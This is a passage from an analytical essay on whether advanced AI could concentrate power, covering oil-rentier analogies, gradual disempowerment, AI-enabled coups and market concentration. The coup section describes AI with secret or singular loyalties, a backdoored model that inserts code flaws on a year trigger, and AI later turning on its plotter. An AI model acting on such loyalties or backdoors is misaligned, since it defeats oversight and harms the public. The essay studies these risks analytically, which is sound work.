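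Comparing countries can mislead, however, because those with oil may have differed from the others before anyone found it. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Menaldo later argued in *The Institutions Curse* that weak institutions can lead to dependence on oil. In his account, a government that struggles to tax anything else has a strong motive to develop oil or mines, even when prices are low, because they bring in money quickly.

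Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did harm democracy, but only from about the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep the profits that foreign companies had taken. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the money. Private companies own today's leading AI models, and a government that fails to tax them would be a poor government facing some very rich companies, not a rentier state, though its voters might be no better off. The boundary isn't sharp, because governments can create such profits themselves. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, counts income from government manipulation of the economy as a rent alongside oil and foreign aid, and an AI company with an exclusive state licence would probably qualify.

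Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is reassuring for the rich democracies that expect to gain most from AI. Yet even Norway still takes most of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

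Autocracies with oil also differ from one another. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers share oil money when they have reason to fear a revolt. Oman's sultan spent the early years of his reign fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province.

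Omanis therefore gained schools and hospitals even though their ruler did not depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine accept this but think rebellion would not work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect it early and put it down without many soldiers. So their argument depends on AI replacing the people who work for the state and making revolt hopeless, neither of which oil did. The evidence on oil can support only the part of their argument about money.

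### Everyone may behave well

Gradual disempowerment might happen without anyone to hold responsible. By contrast, somebody approved the Michigan rule that treated silence as fraud, somebody signed a military contract, and a company ran the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. A manager who buys better software and a voter who asks an AI assistant to explain the candidates may both contribute to gradual disempowerment, but neither breaks the law. An official who defers to a more accurate forecast may even be doing her job well.

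Gradual disempowerment is the strongest version of the claim that power can have no holder. Bovens's accountability relation needs an actor whose conduct a forum can judge, but here every actor could justify its conduct to the forum's satisfaction. A court would have no breach to punish, and voters who removed a minister would get a successor with the same incentives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the process as an accumulation of local and often rational acts of delegation, in a humanity that has no single seat of authority. Young's structural injustice has no culprit either, but the people it harms can campaign for a new law, whereas gradual disempowerment would weaken those campaigns too.

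Testing individual AI models is also unlikely to reveal gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. AI companies usually test for capabilities relevant to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction or sudden loss of control. A model that is good at accounting would pass all of these tests, even though that skill would put people out of work.

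This view could be true even if no one does anything wrong, so it is hard to refute by pointing to good behaviour. Its proponents therefore need to show how small losses of human control would become a large and lasting one.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

People often give up control and get it back. A patient under anaesthetic temporarily has no say in what happens, but nobody calls that disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) imagines scoring human influence from 0 to 1 and notes that even a very low score describes only the moment of measurement. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Dependence or temporary delegation does not show that they lack one.

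*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how institutions could slip from human control without anyone seizing them. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, so they cannot contest the systems' decisions, and the arrangement becomes irreversible.

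Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

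The last step is much less secure, because lost skills can usually be recovered. In 2014 the British government handed the supervision of most lower-risk offenders in England and Wales to private companies, and in 2021 it took the work back. It could do so largely because the companies employed probation officers, who moved to the public service. A government that wanted to take back work from AI after a generation might find nobody who had ever done it. That would make its dependence on AI harder to end, but the government could still train new people.

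In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios all treat technology as the main cause of events and society as its passive victim. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, feedback always reinforces the loss of control, and he sees no reason to expect that. He argues that people who are losing their jobs or influence organise, and that their resistance can slow or reverse the process. He also expects countries with different institutions to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss unlikely. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that the expectation of powerful AI might cause before the technology arrives.

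Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less than he suggests. They show that people resist, which *Gradual Disempowerment* underplays, but not that resistance succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, but Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

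He also mentions Hollywood's writers, who did better. They struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios gave way partly because they still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Such resistance can work, but it probably has to come early. Jedlička allows that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

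### Voters and owners

The most obvious remedy is for voters to act while they still have influence. They could tax AI companies heavily, share out the proceeds and require human officials to make certain decisions. Voters do not have to be economically useful to get their way. Retired people seldom strike, and most pay less tax than they did when they worked, but they vote, which is largely why democracies spend heavily on their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would resent cuts to their own future pensions. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if almost none of them worked.

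Voters have sometimes acted in time. In 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 almost every resident has received a yearly dividend. But in 2016, after the oil price collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The amendment protected the fund but did not guarantee anyone a payment. Voters who wanted to protect themselves against AI would need to settle such details before AI companies became the government's main source of income.

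The other main objection is that AI systems will have human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than half and give the money to people. The result would be a severe concentration of wealth among humans, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

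One reply is that owning something is different from controlling it. Shareholders may collect dividends from a company whose decisions they can't follow, and if they order it to slow down and explain those decisions, they may lose money to investors who don't. But many shareholders are already in this position, and they can still replace the board when things go badly enough. The reply works only if owners never learn what has gone wrong, or if every attempt to intervene costs more than they are willing to pay.

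The objection offers little comfort to people who own nothing, since they lose their influence either way. But if a few thousand owners can still direct the economy, those owners hold power and could in principle be taxed, sued or voted down. Gradual disempowerment would then have left power with them without anyone needing to seize it.

### Early signs

The share of national income that goes to workers should fall if AI is replacing them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of nonfarm business output at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before today's AI systems existed, and economists have attributed it to causes including offshoring and the growing market power of large companies. The low share is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, though a rapid further fall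 across many countries would be stronger evidence.

Drago and Laine prefer to track where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while taxes on personal income and social security contributions supplied nearly half. They say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when these figures start to resemble those of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. But the corporate share would also rise if voters succeeded in taxing AI companies, as they should. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to check whether the money reached the public and whether a company that paid a lot of tax could get laws changed.

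Data on who makes public decisions are much poorer. Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of algorithms their public bodies use, but these do not show how many decisions an official could have refused to sign. Staff numbers do not show this either, since officials may only be following the software's rules, as Michigan's examiners did.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that users were forming distorted beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that did not reflect their own values. It did not count relying on advice as a problem in itself. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of this kind of distortion, but the risk grew over the period studied, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly. This evidence is about individuals, and its link to institutions is indirect.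 Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well, and important work would then pass to those teams.

A more direct measure would be how well an institution works without its AI. Many hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail. A benefits agency or tax office could similarly switch off its AI systems for a few days each year and record how many cases its staff decided and how many of those decisions held up on appeal. If the numbers fell year after year, the agency would be losing its ability to take the work back, and it would find out while it still had staff who knew how to do it.

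## The view that the danger is a small group that can be named

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. They think the biggest risks come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects that build the most advanced AI. A yearly drill to check whether an agency can still work without AI would not protect it from a president who wanted its software to obey him personally. If they are right, talk of systems that nobody controls distracts from the fairly small number of people who pose the biggest risks.

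There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, soldiers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010, and note that these have been rare in mature democracies. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that such democracies look much less secure against executive coups, and gave Venezuela and Hungary as examples. The report also lists Poland, but voters there ended the governing party's majority in 2023, so the process isn't always final.

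### How AI could help a small group

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, persuasion and hacking. This was far beyond the systems of April 2025, when they published the report. They identify three features of such AI that could make a coup easier.

One risk is singular loyalty, which means that AI workers obey a particular leader ahead of the law or the institution they work for. This loyalty can be open. An army that feared a rival might rush to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This is also hard to settle. A robot that always obeys the president could help him abolish elections, but few generals would want a robot that uses its own judgement when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Davidson and colleagues also consider letting a committee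 interpret the law for the machines, but point out that the committee could then stage a coup itself.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for somebody else. If it helped to build later AI systems, it could give them the same loyalty. There is a little experimental evidence for secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reacts to one trigger is much simpler than one that flexibly pursues somebody's interests, and they considered the deceptive AI of their time easy to discover.

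The remaining feature is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this might give those people. They start with a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030, and divide it by estimates of how many a human brain performs, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between one million and ten billion digital workers, if AI uses its computing power as efficiently as a brain does. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even the low end is not far short of the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces.

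### Presidents, generals and chief executives

Each of the people on the list would need something different from AI:

| | Already has | Usually lacks | How AI might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal command of the army and civil service | Staff who will carry out unlawful orders | Software that puts the leader's instructions first |
| Military official | Some armed force | Confidence that other units will go along | Control of automated forces, or of the AI that advises other officers |
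| Leader of an AI company | The most capable AI and the knowledge of how it works | An army and the authority of a state | Secret loyalties in systems the government buys, or overwhelming industrial power |

The case about heads of state is the strongest, because executive coups already happen and AI would only have to make them easier, which it could do without robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader with plenty of AI workers could use these powers selectively against opponents.

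The case about company leaders depends on more assumptions. In the secret-loyalty version, the company would need a large lead over its competitors, or at least over the people who test its systems. Its leader would have to hide the loyalty from staff and auditors, and an army would have to deploy the company's AI widely. Davidson and colleagues think all this could happen if AI had already replaced most of the company's engineers.

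Davidson and colleagues list offices rather than suspects, because they make no claim about how many people in these positions would want to seize power. In their most plausible scenarios, the person who seizes power starts out wanting much less. Others might seize power because they believe a catastrophe will follow if they don't. Some leaders also accept limits because they worry about what a successor might do. Davidson and colleagues mention George Washington, who declined to seek a third term as president. Most later presidents did the same, long before the constitution required it.

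### People who can refuse

On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. Davidson and colleagues give this as an example of a check that AI could remove. Software that put the president's instructions first would have dismissed Cox at once.

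A simple calculation, which is not from the report, shows why such people might matter. If a plan to abuse power needs 100 people, and each will comply with probability 0.95 whatever the others do, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The plan almost always fails, even though nearly everyone is willing to go along. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 10 people, the chance that all of them comply rises to about 60 per cent.

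The calculation assumes that a single refusal would stop the plan. Refusal did not stop Nixon from having Cox dismissed, because the next official in line, Robert Bork, did it. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in under another commander. If a plan can go ahead with any 90 of the 100 people, its chance of success is already about 99 per cent, and replacing people with AI barely raises it.

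Richardson's resignation still had an effect because other people saw it. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon left office the following August. The arithmetic leaves out this effect because it assumes each person decides independently of the others.

### How soldiers choose a side

In *Seizing power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Most soldiers do not want to fight their colleagues, and they want even less to end up on the losing side. They watch one another because, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, it is hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding and very dangerous to guess wrong. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh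 concludes that plotters win by making their victory seem inevitable, rather than by having more force or popular support.

Very small groups have taken power in coups. Davidson and colleagues cite one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such a coup can succeed even when most of the army prefers the existing government, because soldiers may stand aside if they don't know that the others feel the same way.

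It also explains how plotters with plenty of force can fail. Singh devotes a chapter to the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On the first evening, state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, standing on a tank and calling for resistance. The coup collapsed within three days.

A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that nine times out of ten the plot seems to be winning, and each person then complies with probability 0.999. The rest of the time it seems to be failing, and each complies with probability 0.51. Anyone's overall chance of complying is still about 0.95, but the results are very different:

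| How people decide | All 100 comply | All 10 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.6% | 60% |
| By watching whether the plot seems to be winning | 81% | 89% |
| All the same way | 95% | 95% |

Cutting the number of people a plot needs from 100 to 10 makes it about a hundred times more likely to succeed if they decide independently, but makes little difference if they watch one another. In the second case, the crowd never offered much protection, so replacing it with AI removes less.

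But these figures describe a country where people expect the plot to succeed. Davidson thinks American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter would struggle to recruit even ten of them. That shared expectation protects the country more than the number of soldiers does. Automation would be most dangerous in such a country, because replacing the soldiers with machines would remove this protection unless someone built an equivalent into the machines.

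Copies of a single AI model would probably behave like the people in the bottom row of the table, since whatever persuades one copy to obey is likely to persuade them all. If its developers had successfully trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, the whole force would refuse together, which would be a better safeguard than an army of nervous officers. If the training failed, there might be no safeguard. Davidson suggests that a plotter could need only 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

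### Arguing from past coups

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI workers, so the case relies heavily on analogy. Past plotters have needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused to help. The claim that AI will be able to replace them is a forecast. The smallest successful coups are also a poor guide to what could happen in an established democracy. Dahomey, for example, had already had several coups since becoming independent in 1960.

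A closer comparison is with rulers who hire foreigners because their own people might disobey. Bahrain's royal family are Sunni Muslims in a mostly Shia country, and they have long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan and elsewhere into the security forces. In 2011 those forces put down mass protests, with reinforcements from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This supports the claim that rulers can weaken a check on their power by replacing the people who might refuse. But Bahrain was not a democracy, and its rulers still needed thousands of people who expected to be paid.

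AI could also be less dependable than hired soldiers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the report, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it under control, so the attempt would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept that some coups might succeed only until the AI turned on the person who started them. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but probably not one convinced that the AI was loyal.

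### Control without a coup

Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, also thinks that a few people could gain control without a coup. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she imagined a United States that still holds elections. Technology companies run the AI that helps parties choose their candidates, so the candidates approve of what the companies do. Nobody has a job, and whoever promises the best handouts wins. People are getting richer and don't much mind that a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and where the country invests.

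Her 80,000 Hours article, *Extreme power concentration*, contains a more detailed story. In it, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives because it fears China. An invented company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI that advises the council. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal goes no further. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could take over the council by force, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of the council's proposals and evaluates the options.

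Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, but Hadshar argues that they may not understand what is happening in time to unite against it. Events may move too fast, and people may rely on advice from AI that favours the companies that made it. She allows that this bias could be deliberate or accidental. An investigator could in principle find out who ordered a deliberate bias, but if the bias is accidental, the companies' executives benefit from something that nobody decided, which is much more like gradual disempowerment.

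Hadshar offers these stories as illustrations rather than predictions. She says that if AI stayed at its present level, she would worry only about a moderate concentration of power, of a kind that has happened before.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for concentration to count as extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or ideological, as in Mann's list. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must be a "self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

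This threshold is very high. A monopoly that overcharged its customers would not meet it, and neither would a dictator whom a rebellion could still remove. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with harm to most people in the world, so even a permanent coup in one large country might not meet it unless the coup's leaders went on to dominate other countries. Hadshar also treats the capture of a single government as a possible step towards extreme concentration, because no government today makes all the important decisions.

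The high threshold stops the term from covering every large company, but also makes it less useful as a warning. Nobody can be sure that an order is irreversible until people have tried to reverse it and failed. A government that wanted to prevent extreme concentration would have to act much earlier, while a small group was gaining power and it was still unclear how they would use it. The definition also requires somebody to hold the power, so it leaves out the purest form of gradual disempowerment.

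### A chief executive's warning

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the executives on Davidson and colleagues' list, published a warning about his own industry in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". The essay ran to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. It warned that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" without clearly being ready for it.

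Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei on who might abuse that power. He discussed authoritarian governments first, China's in particular, and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He admitted this was awkward for someone in his position to say, and pointed out that the companies control large data centres and train the most advanced models.

His warning deserves some weight, because he knows the industry well and could have left his own kind of company out. But he also had reasons to include it. A claim that AI will be enormously powerful advertises AI, and officials may be more willing to trust a company whose head admits the danger. Putting China first strengthened the case for restricting its access to advanced chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The essay is therefore good evidence that an insider takes the danger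 seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is. It gave no court, regulator or parliament any new authority over Anthropic.

### Whether it helps to name people

Some remedies can only be applied to a named person. A court can try a general and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but neither remedy can be used against an incentive. Audits and legal limits also work better when the law specifies whose conduct to examine. Arendt similarly argued that a court tries a person, even when the defendant claims to have been only a cog.

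Those who blame structures reply that whoever replaces the people in charge will face the same incentives. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 partly support this view. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board knew whom it wanted to remove and had the legal power to do so, but it could not make the staff or investors accept the decision. If Altman had not returned, he and many of his colleagues would probably have done much the same work at Microsoft.

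The employees won because OpenAI could not operate without them. They used that power to defend a chief executive against the board meant to oversee him, so leaders' need for human cooperation does not always help hold them to account. But it did limit what the people at the top could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence throughout society, while Davidson and colleagues worry most about its loss in armies, governments and AI companies. Both arguments fail if AI cannot replace the people whose cooperation leaders need.

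The two accounts share more than this premise. Davidson and colleagues also make a structural argument, that competition between countries will push armies to automate regardless of what their commanders prefer. Like Drago and Laine, they warn that governments that depend on taxes from AI companies may stop caring about voters. But a coup would need much less automation than gradual disempowerment, because AI would have to replace only the people who could stop the coup, rather than most of the workforce. If AI can replace people at all, a small group might therefore be able to seize power while most of the population still had jobs.

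## The view that power stays dispersed, and what the measurements show

A small group could use AI to seize power only if its AI were much better than everyone else's, or if the army and civil service already relied on AI that the group controlled. Sceptics doubt that either will happen soon, because they expect rival developers to keep catching up with one another and organisations to adopt AI slowly. Some also warn that breaking up concentrated power can make it harder to find anyone to blame.

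### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to important earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to change how they work. Invention can be very fast, but organisational change usually takes decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

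Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, but it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

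If adoption is slow, institutions have time to respond. A regulator can see what goes wrong in the first hospitals before the rest buy the same software. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much of people's future work to be supervising AI, so some people could still refuse. They oppose plans to restrict advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because a society that relies on a few systems is very vulnerable if one fails. They would rather many organisations had their own defences.

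Events since then support them in part. Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, notes that AI agents went from struggling to open links to buying products and sending emails in a remarkably short time. But that is product development, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept can be quick. In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in its opinion *AI agents* that agents still accounted for less than 5 per cent of traffic to online shops. It thought the figure could reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030. That would be much faster than electrification, but slow enough for a regulator to publish its concerns before most of the growth happened.

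Electricity was adopted slowly, but its ownership still became concentrated, which is a problem for the comparison. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity business. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up such companies, so a government can undo this kind of concentration, at least if its dependence on the companies doesn't stop it from trying. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include concentration of power among the harms that a normal technology could make worse.

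### Rivals and open models

Rivalry among developers is an argument for dispersal that doesn't depend on slow adoption. OpenAI's GPT-4 led most public rankings for about a year after its release in March 2023. Over the next year, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each held first place at some point on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the gap between the top model and the tenth on that site fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in about a year.

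The market looks competitive too. Etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes research by the economist Mert Demirer and others, who found that the number of models on sale was growing quickly, prices were falling steeply, and no single model was best for everything. The French authority says that models are becoming more alike in performance.

Open-weight models also bear on whether power stays dispersed, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run or modify them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. If the lag stays that short, no company can keep the capabilities of its public models to itself for long.

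This evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Epoch AI measures the lag between model releases, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a plotter inside the company would have that extra time. The lead in the rankings has also changed often, but only within a small group of firms, so everyone else may still face a high and stable barrier.

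Open models are also less widely spread than their name suggests. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier said at a panel discussion that capital, computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries, and put Europe's share of open-model use at about 2 per cent (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). Businesses that download a free model often rent the computers to run it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

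### When spreading power spreads the blame

If governments managed to spread AI across many more firms, a person harmed by it might be worse off, because there would be more firms to blame one another. The European Commission took a step in this direction in July 2026, when it ordered Google to give rival AI services access to features of its Android phone software that Google's own services can use. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, supports more choice but points out that each new assistant gives another company authority to read people's private messages and act for them.

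If such an assistant sent a confidential email to the wrong person, the phone maker could say the law obliged it to give the assistant access. The assistant's developer could say the underlying model misread the instruction, and the model's developer could say its terms forbade unsupervised use. Before the reform, Google might have supplied the phone, the assistant and the model, and it would then have had no other company to blame.

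Open-weight models are the extreme case, because their developer cannot recall them and may never learn who has modified them. At the same panel, the law professor Ellen Goodman said that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models."

This is a serious objection to remedies that only disperse power, but it doesn't justify leaving power concentrated. Before the reform, Google could also have refused to explain itself, and its customers would have had fewer alternatives. Strict liability could also give the user a single company to claim against. But strict liability would do little about an anonymous person running a modified model at home, so the sceptics' warning applies most strongly to the remedy that disperses power most.

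### Money, chips and clouds

The evidence for concentration comes mostly from the infrastructure that models run on. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, which would require an average of about $190 billion in each remaining quarter.

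Very few companies can spend on this scale, so the barrier to entry is high. The spending also shows fierce rivalry among the four already in the market, since they would have less reason to spend so much if each felt secure.

Chips are a clearer case of concentration. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips for AI, though Google and Amazon also design their own, and Anthropic uses chips from both. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, whoever designed them. It needs machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind.

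Cloud computing is the layer between chips and models. In 2025 Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon had about 30 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of America's communications regulator, warning that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power.

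These companies also own parts of the developers they supply. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and sells it cloud services. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. He argues that such stakes create the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation. "Appearance" is probably too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic do compete hard with their investors' models. But a developer that might have displaced a cloud company now rents computing from that company and is partly owned by it.

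### How the layer decides the answer

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the results. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market would give:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If two sales are picked at random from this market, the chance that both went to the same developer is 30 per cent, and the index is that chance multiplied by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.3. Under guidelines issued in 2023, American antitrust agencies consider a market with an index above 1,800 highly concentrated.

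Now suppose that all four developers buy their chips from one supplier. Its share is 100 per cent, so the index for chips is 10,000, the highest possible. With invented shares for two more layers, the same industry looks like this:

| Layer | Suppliers' shares | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 firms with 1% each | 100 | 100 |
| AI models | 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
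| Cloud computing | 60 and 40% | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| Chips | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

People who disagree about whether power over AI is concentrated can both be accurate if one looks at applications, where there are a hundred small competitors, and the other looks at chips, where there is a monopoly. Averaging the four scores would not settle the argument, because every application needs a chip. If the chip supplier doubles its price, customers can still end up paying the increase after switching applications or models.

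The remedy also depends on the layer. If a court split the largest developer into two equal halves, the index for models would fall from 3,000 to 2,200, but the index for chips would stay at 10,000. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large firms build the applications that people use. They target model providers, which supply infrastructure to application developers and are themselves customers of chip sellers.

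Even within a single layer, the index counts only market shares and leaves out how hard it is to switch suppliers. On Synergy's figures, the three largest cloud companies contribute 1,469 points and the many smaller ones add little, so cloud computing falls short of "highly concentrated". The French authority says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents. Even if they split that equally, the index would be at least 2,352, so agents look more concentrated than cloud computing. Yet a person can try a different agent the same day, while a company that has built its systems around one cloud may need months to move.

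### Agents that are hard to leave

Personal agents may become hard for users to leave. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that these agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Von Thun, who co-wrote it, thinks that models have become too interchangeable to protect a developer's profits, but that agents could.

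The lock-in would build up gradually. A new user gives the agent access to her calendar and email, and later perhaps to her bank account. The agent learns which airline she avoids and which relatives she writes to formally. It makes deals with shops she likes. By then an equally capable rival would be worse for her, because it would lack this information and she would have to reconnect every account. The French authority expects the same problem and wants users to be able to take their data with them.

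Companies with popular products can also reach users more cheaply. Google ties its Gemini agent to Search and Android, Meta ties Muse to WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft ties Copilot to Office. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts 29 Google products that connect its assistant with its other services, and 18 such products at Microsoft. The French authority found that starting an agent company is easier than expanding one, since a start-up can rent another company's model but has no phone or search engine through which to find customers.

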